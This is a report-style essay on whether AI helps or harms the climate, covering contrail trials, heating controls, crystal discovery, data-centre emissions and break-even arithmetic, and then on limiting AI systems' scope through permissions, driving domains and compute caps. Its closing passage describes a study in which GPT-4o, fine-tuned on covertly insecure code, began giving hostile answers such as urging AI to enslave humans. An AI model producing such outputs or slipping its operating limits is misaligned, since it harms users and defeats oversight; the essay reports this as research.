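Only the first row is a fully random comparison. Dispatchers used the contrail plans less when they were busy, perhaps because of storms, so the flights in the other rows may have differed from the control group in other ways. To check this, the team compared the routes in the last row with the routes the software would otherwise have suggested for the same flights, and found a smaller but still large forecast reduction of 49%.

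Contrail plans explain less than half of the 11.6% reduction in the first row. Dispatchers released these plans for about 15% of flights, and those flights produced 29.5% fewer contrails, which amounts to a reduction of about 4.5% across the whole group. The rest must come from chance or from other differences between the groups, and the confidence interval is wide enough to allow for that.

The planes that followed plans to avoid contrails used about as much fuel as the control group, although the trial was too small to rule out a difference of about 1%. Google, the airline and their partners measured the results themselves, but they ran the satellite analysis only after the trial had ended. They counted visible contrails and estimated warming from averages for the place, season and time of day. The trial is therefore good evidence that the method prevents contrails, but weaker evidence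 of how much warming that avoids.

Inaccurate contrail forecasts have been a serious problem. In one avoidance scheme simulated in *A scalable system to measure contrail formation on a per-flight basis* (2023), 85% of the rerouted flights would not have produced a detectable contrail on their original routes. By 2025, the larger problem was getting dispatchers to use the new routes. They took part voluntarily, disliked plans with climbs and descents in mid-flight, and couldn't see the contrail regions from the side. Better software for dispatchers and clearer instructions from the airline would probably prevent more contrails than a more capable model.

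### Heating and cooling

DeepMind announced in 2016 that its software had cut the energy used to cool a Google data centre by 40%. A later system, tested live in two commercial buildings, saved about 9% in one and 13% in the other. The developers of each system measured the savings themselves. The later results are probably the better guide for ordinary buildings, since few resemble a data centre.

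At the COP31 climate summit in November 2026, the Carbon Trust, a British climate consultancy, gave the example of a Swedish project with sensors in 21,000 apartments (The Irish Times, *AI arrives at Cop31 as both climate ally and climate problem*, 2026). Systems like this measure indoor temperature, predict how much heat each part of a building will need, and supply no more than that. The Swedish energy company Vattenfall, whose version uses weather forecasts and solar radiation, says it has reduced energy use in buildings in Gustavsberg, near Stockholm, by about 20%, or about 30% when combined with other measures. GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators, cites a study of 356 buildings in Finland and Sweden that found net reductions in energy use and emissions.

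The savings are plausible, but it is hard to tell how much of them comes from AI. Many older heating systems respond only to the outdoor temperature. Adding indoor sensors and an ordinary thermostat-like control usually saves energy without machine learning. Suppose a building uses 100 units of heat with the old system, 88 with sensors and ordinary control, and 80 with sensors and AI. The supplier can truthfully advertise a saving of 20%, but AI contributed only eight of the 20 units. Renovation can also make AI's contribution harder to measure. The European Investment Bank's *RIKSENERGY* (2024) describes a programme that combined sensors for more than 20,000 Swedish apartments with the refurbishment of 29 properties, including new heating and ventilation equipment.

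The same energy saving can cut emissions by different amounts, depending on the fuel. Swedish district heating burns mostly waste and biomass, so a unit of heat saved in Stockholm avoids much less fossil carbon than one saved in a Polish city that heats with coal. The Carbon Trust tried out an international standard for counting avoided emissions on heating software from the company Kiona, and the European Green Digital Coalition (2026), which technology companies founded in 2021, has its own method. These methods depend on an estimate of what emissions would have been without the software, and the companies that sell the software benefit from a high estimate.

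| Task | Compared with | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-range weather forecasts | Physics-based IFS | Errors 5% to 15% lower | ECMWF |
| Land temperature, three days ahead | IFS ensemble after correction | About 3% to 13% better | Wessel and colleagues, with my arithmetic |
| Contrail avoidance | Randomly assigned control flights | 11.6% fewer visible contrails | Sankar and colleagues |
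| Heating in Gustavsberg | Use without the software | About 20% less energy | Vattenfall |

Of these results, only the contrail trial had a randomised control group, and contrails aren't carbon dioxide emissions. The heating result is closest to a cut in emissions, but it is a company's own figure and measures energy rather than emissions.

### Hundreds of thousands of crystals

Hopes for AI are highest in materials research, since a better battery or solar cell could cut emissions worldwide. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, including about 380,000 that should be stable.

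GNoME generates candidate crystals, for example by swapping elements in known ones. A neural network predicts the energy of each candidate, a slower quantum-mechanical calculation checks the promising ones, and the results go back into the training data. A crystal counts as stable if it has less energy than any combination of other known compounds it could break down into. Laboratories had already made 736 of the structures independently, which is decent evidence that the predictions are realistic.

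The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were trivial variations on known materials, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They still thought the method was sound and expected the list to contain some real discoveries.

Part of the dispute is about what "new" means. The calculations assume that every atom has a fixed place in a perfectly ordered crystal, but in real materials, similar atoms often swap places at random. The software can list an ordered version of a known disordered material as a discovery. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that used DeepMind's data to help choose its targets, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists reanalysed the measurements and concluded that none of the compounds was new,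 largely because the lab had mistaken known disordered materials for new ordered ones.

A new, stable crystal may still be useless. A battery material, for example, also has to let lithium move through it, last thousands of charges and be cheap to make. DeepMind identified 528 possible lithium conductors, but researchers still have to make and test them.

### Are general models overtaking specialised ones?

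People who expect general-purpose models to replace these tools can cite programming and mathematics. In 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on competitive programming. It had trained one specially for contests and given it hand-written strategies for choosing among its attempts. The other, o3, a general reasoning model without that help, did better.

Mathematics changed just as quickly. In 2024 two specialised DeepMind systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of Google's general-purpose Gemini model reached gold-medal standard within the contest's time limit, working from the problems in plain English. General models have since been used on research problems.

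Specialised models still lead in weather forecasting and protein structure prediction. In 2026, Wessel's and Chalumeau's teams compared learned forecasters with physics-based models, and neither evaluation included a language model. In 2024, the leading entries in CASP, a blind competition for predicting protein structures, relied heavily on AlphaFold. These are not quite direct contests between specialised models and chatbots, because few people seriously propose that a chatbot should do either job unaided.

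Language models are poorly suited to forecasting global weather, partly because a forecast contains so many numbers. A common global grid has 1,038,240 points with about 80 variables at each, so one step of a forecast has about 83 million numbers. A language model that wrote a thousand numbers a second would need 23 hours for that step, while a machine-learning weather model can finish a whole forecast in minutes. The text that language models learn from also includes a lot of mathematics and code but very little of the hourly temperature and wind data that weather models learn from.

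Specialised models may not always lead. Developers could train a single network on both text and weather data, and broader models already show signs of doing well within a field. Microsoft's Aurora, published in 2025, learned from many kinds of atmospheric data. Its developers then adapted it to air pollution, ocean waves and cyclone tracks, and report that it beat the existing forecasting systems in each. ECMWF has added waves to AIFS and reports better medium-range wave forecasts than from its physics model. A tool for one narrow task may well lose to a model of the whole atmosphere and ocean, but people who want to put the money into larger language models would still consider that model specialised.

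The argument that general systems overtake specialised ones therefore has support mainly for the parts of climate work that consist of code, mathematics or text. A government that needs flood forecasts next year has no good reason to wait for a general model to make them.

We may not have to choose between general and task-specific AI, since a general-purpose model can call a specialised one as a tool. If a grid operator asks a language model how much wind power to expect on Thursday, the model can request a forecast from ECMWF's AIFS, write a short program to convert wind speed into power, and explain the result. The forecast is just as accurate, and more people can use it. But the error rates that ECMWF publishes apply only to the forecast. If the language model requests the wrong day or confuses two units of wind speed, the operator gets a wrong answer even though the forecast is accurate,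 so the whole system needs its own tests.

General models can also help improve computing systems. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select the ones that work. Google says AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to its computers, which recovers on average 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity. Whether this saves any electricity depends on how Google uses the recovered capacity.

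## Do AI's emissions savings outweigh its energy use?

In theory, AI could cut carbon dioxide emissions by several times the amount that all the world's data centres emit. These buildings house the computers that train and run AI models, as well as most of the internet. But most of the savings are forecasts, while the data centres are already producing emissions. The AI tools expected to produce most of the savings also account for little of the growth in electricity use.

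### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is about 1.5% of the 32,402 TWh that Hindustan Times reports the world generated that year. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' use grew 17% that year, while total electricity demand grew 3%. Use at sites built mainly for AI grew 50%.

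In April 2026 the IEA expected data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) raised this to about 1,000 TWh in November. AI sites cause about 75% of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Biswas's *US, China lead AI expansion* puts the extra electricity at 350 TWh a year, more than Great Britain uses.

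The April report also projects that AI sites will triple their electricity use by 2030. If that adds 350 TWh, their use would rise from about 175 TWh to 525 TWh, slightly more than half of the projected total for all data centres. The rest would go to email, video, banking and other online services.

Demand is hard to forecast much further ahead. In 2025 the IEA's estimates of data centre electricity use in 2035 ranged from 700 to 1,700 TWh, according to The Irish Times' *AI data centre growth means more coal and gas plants, IEA says* (2025). The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If simple AI queries replaced every ordinary web search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating a video, reasoning at length or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple answer, and people are doing more of all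 three. Shortages of memory chips and power equipment are also slowing construction, so demand could grow faster once manufacturers catch up.

### Where the electricity comes from

*CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports the IEA's forecast of which fuels will power data centres. In the United States, gas will supply about 60% of their electricity in 2030. Coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for China's AI data centres, and renewables will supply around 70% for data centres in the European Union.

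The April report projects that data centres' emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, only about 2% of the emissions from generating electricity. That implies about 175 million tonnes now, and a 70% rise would bring the total to about 300 million in 2030.

A study in the journal Patterns estimated AI's own share at 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes in 2025, although The News International's *Is AI really fighting climate change?* gives this range as the total for data centres. AI sites use about 36% of data centres' electricity by the estimate above, which would make them responsible for about 63 million tonnes, within the study's range.

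These totals leave out emissions from making chips and from the steel and cement in the buildings, as Radio America's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* (2025) points out. That may partly explain why the IEA's figures add up to about 1.4 billion tonnes from 2025 to 2030, well below Morgan Stanley's 2.5 billion.

Technology companies reply that they buy a lot of clean power. Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the full version of the IEA's April report, found that data centre companies have renewable energy contracts equal to almost half of the sector's current consumption. But as allAfrica notes, signing a contract doesn't necessarily add clean power to the grid. If a data centre buys the output of an existing hydroelectric dam, the dam's former customers may have to use gas instead, so the grid may burn more fuel even though the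 company truthfully reports using clean electricity.

Even new clean power has other uses. Suppose a country builds wind farms that produce 100 TWh a year. Using that power to run heat pumps in place of gas boilers would avoid roughly 65 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, but the boilers would keep running if data centres used the power instead. Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies the environmental effects of digital infrastructure, says in The Straits Times' *AI boom could increase reliance on fossil fuels, strain grids* that data centres can compete with transport, heating and industry for both electricity and grid capacity.

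Old fossil fuel plants are staying open too. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) reports that American coal use rose partly because the Trump administration pushed to delay plant closures to meet data centre demand. American developers also plan about 180 gigawatts of new gas plants for data centres, according to Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers*. Most of these may never be built. In April the IEA expected gas plants on data centre sites to reach only 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. It also found that about a fifth of the American projects it tracked had begun land clearing or construction.

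Data centres' demand for electricity also does some good. By the end of 2025, data centre companies had agreed to buy power from 45 gigawatts of small modular reactors, a new type of nuclear plant, up from 25 gigawatts a year earlier. If these orders make the reactors cheaper, everyone else's electricity could become cleaner, but the first ones aren't due until around 2030.

### Where the savings estimates come from

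The IEA's estimate is the most cautious of the three often cited. The agency found that uses of AI that are already well documented could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, more than twice the IEA's highest projection of data centres' energy use that year. The News International puts the corresponding emissions cut at up to 5% of the world's total. The savings would come, for example, from better control of factories, heating and cooling, and from finding methane leaks.

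These savings depend on companies adopting the tools. The energy companies that the IEA surveyed named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle. Data is also scarce, because open data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. According to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, the result is that billions are going into data centres while the energy sector is slow to adopt AI.

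Nicholas Stern's team is more optimistic. In *Green and intelligent*, published in 2025, the team estimated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, while AI itself would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion. They looked at three sectors and estimated how much AI could improve low-carbon technologies or speed up their adoption:

| Sector | Main way AI helps | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) |
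|---|---|---|
| Power | More output from wind and solar | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Better and cheaper alternative proteins | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Cars | Faster adoption of electric and shared cars | 0.5 to 0.6 |

Nearly all of the uncertainty is about food. The top of the range requires a very large number of people to replace meat and milk with substitutes within a decade. AI may make this easier by improving the taste, but it can't make anyone switch. The estimate also credits AI with speeding up technologies that governments and manufacturers are promoting anyway.

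The boldest near-term claim is that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. Google made it in a 2023 blog post, based on work by the consulting firm BCG. BCG had published the figure in 2021, equating it to 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes a year, and attributed it to its experience with clients. Companies that hire consultants to cut their emissions are probably more willing and better equipped to do it than most. Scaling their results up to the whole world suggests what might be possible if everyone acted like them, but it is a poor forecast of what will happen by 2030.

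### The "AI climate hoax" analysis

In *The AI Climate Hoax*, published in February 2026, the energy analyst Ketan Joshi collected 154 prominent statements by technology companies and the IEA about AI's benefits for the climate. He recorded which type of AI each statement referred to and what evidence it cited.

He found that 26% cited published academic research and 36% cited no evidence. The others relied on weaker sources, such as corporate websites. Most of the claimed benefits came from what he calls traditional AI, such as forecasting models, rather than generative AI. He found no case in which a popular tool such as Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot had produced a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions. He accuses the industry of a bait-and-switch, in which companies use the benefits of one kind of AI to justify the energy use of another.

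Joshi assessed the evidence companies cite, so a real saving counts as unsupported if the company didn't link to a study. A peer-reviewed paper can also model a saving that nobody has measured, so academic publication doesn't prove that the saving occurred. He sampled prominent claims, which are likely to be the most promotional. Campaign groups, including Climate Action Against Disinformation, commissioned the report and had an interest in its result, just as Google has in its own figure.

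His finding about chatbots is the hardest for the industry to dismiss, because one good counterexample would refute it. But any saving from a chatbot would be hard to verify. For example, an engineer who uses Copilot to write a heating controller will probably credit the saving to the controller rather than to Copilot.

### How much of the saving has to be real?

AI breaks even when its actual savings equal the emissions it causes. The share of a claimed saving that has to be real is therefore:

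break-even share = emissions caused / saving claimed

A real saving counts only if it is also additional, meaning it wouldn't have happened without AI. In the earlier example of the heated building, only 40% of the advertised saving was additional.

The table applies the formula to all three estimates. It takes the IEA's 5% as 1.5 billion tonnes, which assumes that world energy emissions fall to about 30 billion tonnes. It uses Stern's team's own estimate of AI's emissions, but for the other two it counts all data centre emissions as AI's.

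| Estimate | Claimed saving (billion tonnes) | Emissions (billion tonnes) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2035 | 1.5 | 0.35 | 23% |
| IEA, 2035, if data centres' emissions grow by 180% | 1.5 | 0.49 | 33% |
| Stern's team, 2035, best case | 5.4 | 0.4 | 7% |
| Stern's team, 2035, worst case | 3.2 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Google and BCG, 2030, high end | 5.3 | 0.30 | 6% |
| Google and BCG, 2030, low end | 2.6 | 0.30 | 12% |

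The second row uses the largest increase that the IEA thought possible in 2025, according to Radio America. The IEA also said then that fears of AI speeding up climate change were "overstated", and this table supports that view. Even if a company claimed three times its real savings, those real savings would still exceed the emissions from AI's energy use in every row but the fourth.

However, nobody has measured what share of the claimed savings is real. Joshi's 26% is not an estimate of it, because he counted statements, and one true statement about steelmaking could account for more carbon than fifty false ones about office software. The optimistic rows have the lowest break-even shares partly because their claims are the largest, and a larger claim can break even with a smaller real share.

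### Which AI gets the credit?

The table does not distinguish between types of AI. Sasha Luccioni, one of the researchers Marcus cites, distinguishes them much as he and Joshi do. She says the AI that is bad for the planet is "mostly generative AI and large language models", while the good kind is often predictive or "old-school".

The IEA doesn't separate general-purpose from narrow AI in its figures, so the split here is hypothetical. Suppose AI causes 200 million of the 350 million tonnes in 2035, 180 million from general-purpose models and 20 million from narrow ones. Suppose also that narrow tools provide 90% of the IEA's 1.5 billion tonnes of savings.

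| | Emissions (million tonnes) | Claimed saving (million tonnes) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 200 | 1,500 | 13% |
| Narrow models | 20 | 1,350 | 1.5% |
| General-purpose models | 180 | 150 | 120% |

AI as a whole easily saves more emissions than its energy use causes. This would be true of narrow models even if almost every claim about them were false. General-purpose models would cause more emissions than they save even if every claim about them were true, and on these numbers they would have to produce at least 12% of all the savings to break even.

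There are two good objections to this. First, some of the credit for narrow models should go to the general-purpose models that help people build them, and there is no agreed way to divide it. Second, the IEA counted only well-documented uses. A new battery or a cheap way to make cement would add to those savings, and Schmidt is betting on results of that kind. The split therefore doesn't refute his bet, but it does mean that he can't use savings from heating controls and contrail forecasts to justify it.

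A government deciding whether to approve a data centre should therefore consider what will run there. Refusing one built for chatbots and video would give up very little of the IEA's 1.5 billion tonnes of emissions savings.

### Rebound effects

When something gets cheaper to use, people use more of it. Economists call the share of the savings lost this way the rebound effect. It can be direct, as when a family with a more efficient heating system keeps the house warmer, or indirect, as when the family uses the money it saved to take a flight.

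If r is the share of the saving lost to rebound, the break-even share rises to:

break-even share with rebound = break-even share / (1 − r)

If rebound cancels 30% of the savings, 33% of the claimed saving has to be real and additional for AI to break even, up from the IEA's 23% without rebound. AI's own electricity use shows the direct rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to more use. The energy needed for each task has fallen tenfold a year, yet AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 because people gave them more and harder tasks.

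The largest rebound could come from economic growth. If AI makes workers more productive, people will have more money to spend, and much of what they buy takes energy to make. The IEA estimates that this could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%, about the same size as the 3% that AI might save. If emissions rose in proportion, growth would add 0.3 to 1.2 billion tonnes. Including the 0.35 billion tonnes from data centres, AI would need to achieve between 43% and 103% of the IEA's estimated emissions savings to break even. At the top of that range, even the full savings would not quite offset the added emissions.

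That is probably too pessimistic, because the IEA expects most of the growth in the service industries of rich countries, which use relatively little energy for each dollar they earn. The extra energy would also provide something people want, so it isn't simply waste. The IEA also finds that energy policies and technologies affect demand much more than an AI boom would. In a country with mostly clean electricity, growth would do far less harm.

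### AI that finds more oil

Narrow AI also contributes to climate change. Oil and gas companies use machine learning to interpret seismic surveys, choose where to drill and keep wells running. In 2019 ExxonMobil and Microsoft said that Microsoft's cloud and AI tools could help raise output in the Permian Basin, an oil region in the south-western United States, by up to 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. Burning that much oil every day would release nearly 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Almost none of this would appear in data centres' emissions figures, because the computers involved would use very little of a data centre's electricity.

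Part of the extra oil would replace oil from somewhere else, so the net effect would be smaller than 8 million tonnes. Claimed savings may also be smaller on net, but companies that count every avoided tonne rarely adjust for this. The oil and gas industry also uses AI to find methane leaks, and the IEA's list includes those benefits. A fair account would include the wells AI helps to open as well as the leaks it helps to close, but nobody seems to have a reliable worldwide figure for the wells.

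### Emissions now, savings later

The break-even shares so far compare savings and emissions in a single year, but cumulative emissions are what matter, and data centres' emissions start before the savings do. On the IEA's figures, data centres will emit about 2.9 billion tonnes from 2026 to 2035.

If AI's claimed savings grow steadily from nothing in 2025 to 1.5 billion tonnes in 2035, they will total about 8.3 billion tonnes, and 35% of them would have to be real to cover the emissions. If companies are slow to adopt the tools and the savings start growing only in 2031, the total drops to 4.5 billion tonnes and the break-even share rises to 64%. Both cases assume the same savings in 2035, so the break-even share for that year alone is 23% in each.

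Even if AI's savings eventually offset its earlier emissions, the planet is warmer in the meantime, and later savings can't reverse some of the damage, such as the loss of a species or a glacier. The savings are also less certain than the emissions, because a gas plant built for a data centre can run for decades whether or not the promised savings arrive.

Companies can cut AI's emissions now, whether or not any forecast comes true. Philip Newell of Climate Action Against Disinformation told The Straits Times that data centres wouldn't need to grow more slowly if companies committed to running them on more wind and solar power backed by batteries.

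### The Antalya pledge

Turkey launched the voluntary Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge on 16 November 2026 at COP31, which it hosted. Signatories promise to use AI for climate solutions and to look at AI's environmental risks. The Straits Times' *UN climate chief highlights AI’s ‘potential’ and ‘peril’ at COP31* reports that Turkey's industry minister announced 80 endorsements without saying how many came from countries and how many from companies.

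At the launch, the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, set a stricter condition: "AI benefits must outweigh its growing costs." He said people couldn't be asked to accept higher bills, more pollution and more inequality today in return for promised benefits later. By that standard, the 1.5 billion tonnes of emissions savings that the IEA thinks possible in 2035 don't count yet, because they haven't been achieved.

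Stiell's condition also covers more than carbon. A data centre could raise electricity bills in Virginia while its software reduces coal use in China, and the world's emissions might fall without benefiting the Virginians who pay those bills. The IEA says data centres don't have to raise prices. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs. Where supply is tight, Nidhi Upadhyaya of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wants the companies to pay for the new infrastructure.

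No one outside the companies has good enough data to check whether AI meets the condition. The IEA has asked them to disclose their energy use more systematically. If they also reported the electricity used for chatbots and video separately from that used for forecasting and control, governments could replace the invented split above with a measured one.

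## Does limiting an AI system's scope make it safer, and do the limits hold?

An AI system that only forecasts floods causes little worry because it can do so little. Engineers and governments try to make more powerful systems similarly safe by limiting where they operate, what people may use them for, or what they can access. These limits often prevent harm, but they tend to loosen over time, and a system can still hurt people while staying within them.

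### How people set limits

Engineers who build self-driving cars write down the conditions in which a car can drive itself, such as particular streets, speeds, hours and kinds of weather. They call these conditions the car's operational design domain. If nobody is at the wheel to take over, the software has to detect when the car is leaving its domain, for example because fog is coming in, and stop the car somewhere safe.

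European law regulates a medical device according to its "intended purpose", the use the manufacturer states in the label, instructions and advertising. The manufacturer needs clinical evidence for that use only. American law has a similar concept. In 2018 the US regulator authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease. It didn't cover children, so a clinic that used the software on them would be going beyond the authorised use.

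Under the EU's AI Act, a system intended for certain sensitive purposes, such as ranking job applicants, counts as high-risk and has to meet stricter requirements. If an employer takes a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to rank applicants, the employer takes on the legal duties of the system's provider. This closes a loophole, but only if somebody finds out what the employer is doing.

Companies limit AI agents mainly through permissions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what it is permitted to do, from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide when and how to do it. A grid operator could limit an agent's action-space by letting it read outage records but not change them, and limit its autonomy by giving it a fixed procedure.

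IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. Users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A person should approve anything high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, such as a large payment or a deletion. The company should also introduce the agent gradually and be able to take it offline.

The framework acknowledges that this approach has weaknesses. A list of permitted tools does very little to restrict an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the agent can do nearly anything a person could do there. People can't watch every step once a company runs many agents, and automation bias gets worse after a system has performed well for a while. IMDA therefore wants companies to audit whether human approval still catches mistakes. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that a May update added case studies on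 this problem and on groups of agents that work together.

According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a government statement, people remain ultimately accountable for what agents do. The framework still leaves each organisation to judge how much remaining risk it can tolerate. That works well enough for an agent that books the company's meeting rooms, but less well for one that manages a power grid, because customers would be the ones to lose power if it failed.

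### Driverless taxis in San Francisco

In June 2022 California allowed Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, to charge for rides in cars with no driver. The cars could use selected streets in San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour, but not in heavy rain or fog. Cruise had reached this point in stages, since California issues separate permits for testing with a person at the wheel, testing without one, and carrying the public. Companies also have to report their collisions.

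Fourteen months later, regulators let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides anywhere in the city at any hour, although the fire department complained that the cars got in its way. Within days a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state asked the company to halve its fleet.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, but its software wrongly classified the accident as a side collision and pulled the car over to the kerb, a safety manoeuvre meant for minor crashes. This dragged her about 20 feet and made her injuries worse. The car was within its approved limits for street, time of day and weather. Those limits described the roads well, but they couldn't cover everything that might happen on them.

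California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in 2024. Regulators can supervise a limited system only if they know what it did, and in this case they depended on a company that had a reason to withhold that information.

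Waymo extended its service more slowly. It began sending employees onto Phoenix freeways without a driver in January 2024, but didn't offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025. Its researchers found that over 56.7 million miles without a driver, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The company did the analysis itself, and the result applies only to the kinds of road and weather in which Waymo operates, but it is good evidence that a limited system can be much safer there than the human drivers it replaces.

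Even so, the limits didn't cover every situation. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, and they crossed thousands, but their software sometimes sends remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, a problem that a test of one car at one dark junction would have missed. Cars stood still in the road until Waymo suspended the service.

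### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Regulators gave Cruise more freedom partly because its cars had worked well enough on fewer streets. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern expects the same to happen with AI in general. He argues that people will keep replacing tools, which answer questions and leave the actions to a person, with agents that act, because agents will be worth more.

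Gwern's economic argument is that people slow AI systems down. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, better software can at most double its speed, and a competitor that removes the person will win. Something similar happened in "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

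He also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools. The best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always limit itself to giving an answer. An agent can also choose what to learn from. In a battery laboratory, a tool would make predictions from last year's experiments. An agent could choose the next experiment where its own predictions were least certain, and would probably learn more from the same number of tests. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan might recommend using itself as an agent, since it could be its owner's most useful resource.

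The claim that an agent can always act like a tool assumes, as Gwern acknowledges, that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Even then, the argument compares performance and has little to do with safety, because an agent that is able to refrain from acting may still act.

Drexler answers the argument about learning by pointing out that a thousand self-driving cars together gather experience a thousand times as fast as one, and their developer can train a new version on all of it. The learning can happen at the company, where engineers can test each version before releasing it, while the cars on the road keep fixed software. This preserves most of the benefit that Gwern describes without letting each car experiment, but it doesn't solve the problem of waiting for a person to approve a trade.

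On speed, Drexler relies on his distinction between tactics and strategy, arguing that people can take their time over strategy. But he concedes that there is no clear boundary between safe services and dangerous agents, and he expects somebody to build general agents unless others prevent it.

Aguirre's side wants to use the law for prevention. Keep the Future Human proposes liability rules and caps on computing power, backed by tracking how much computing power developers use and by safety standards that get stricter as a system's capability and risk increase. It quotes Stuart Russell's view that people can have the enormous benefits they expect from AGI without building it.

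However, a fixed cap on computing power would gradually stop working. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third every year. After four years, developers could get results under the cap that would originally have taken about 81 times as much computation (3⁴). Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability steady. They would also have more people to watch, because Genewein, Franklin and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a given AI workload falls by at least three quarters each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

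Gwern is probably right that there is pressure to adopt agents, but he accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow or stop their adoption. Autopilots have handled most of a long flight for decades, yet large passenger planes still carry two pilots because regulators insist on it. Every airline has to pay for two, so obeying the rule puts none of them at a disadvantage, and plane crashes are widely noticed. Companies that use agents to process planning applications have neither of those reasons to be careful, since a competitor in another country may face no such rule and a wrongly rejected wind farm doesn't make the news.

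### Can developers make a general model narrow?

Developers could try to remove the abilities a general-purpose model doesn't need for its task, instead of only restricting what it is allowed to do. A model that could only write software for heating controls would be cheaper to run and would have fewer dangerous abilities to restrain. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) investigated one difficulty in training a narrow model from scratch and another in cutting down a general one.

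One study used an artificial puzzle to examine training. Each example contains 64 bits (ones and zeros), and the network has to say whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Four simple tasks each use their own four bits, and a compound task uses all 16.

The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the five tasks, and 27 of them learned the compound task within two billion examples, although only a fifth of the examples were of that task. They then trained another 40 networks on the compound task alone, with the same limit, and none learned it. The networks trained on the mixture probably learned the four simple tasks first and then combined the answers, so they never had to work out a pattern in 16 bits from scratch.

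So in some cases broad training is the quickest way to teach a narrow skill. But Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived", and point out that developers can train a self-driving car without first teaching it to read. The weather models are another example of a narrow skill learned without broad training. Writing a useful review of a wind farm application may be more like the compound task, because it draws on law, engineering and ordinary language.

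If broad training is necessary, developers can try to narrow the finished model. One method is pruning, which removes the parts of a network that matter least to the intended task. This is difficult because skills usually share neurons. In some of the puzzle networks, the researchers pruned as much as they could while keeping one compound skill, but a little extra training partly restored another they had meant to remove.

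They had more success when they first trained the network a little further with a penalty on its weights:

penalty = sum over all neurons of √(sum of the squares of that neuron's weights)

The training program then minimises the errors on the wanted task plus a multiple of this penalty. Keeping a neuron in use adds to the penalty, so training shrinks the ones the task doesn't need towards zero. After this, the researchers could prune more of the puzzle network, and they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at all.

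They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialise it in the programming language Python. For a given size and amount of data, pruning followed by some retraining worked better than training a small model from scratch or training it to copy a larger one. But removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python, so the method hadn't found a separate set of Python neurons. The team also didn't test what else the smaller models could still do, so the results leave open whether they had lost any dangerous abilities.

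Additional training on a narrow task can also have effects far outside it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers, including some recommending that AI enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions. The effect didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code to use in a class, so the insecure code alone can't explain it.

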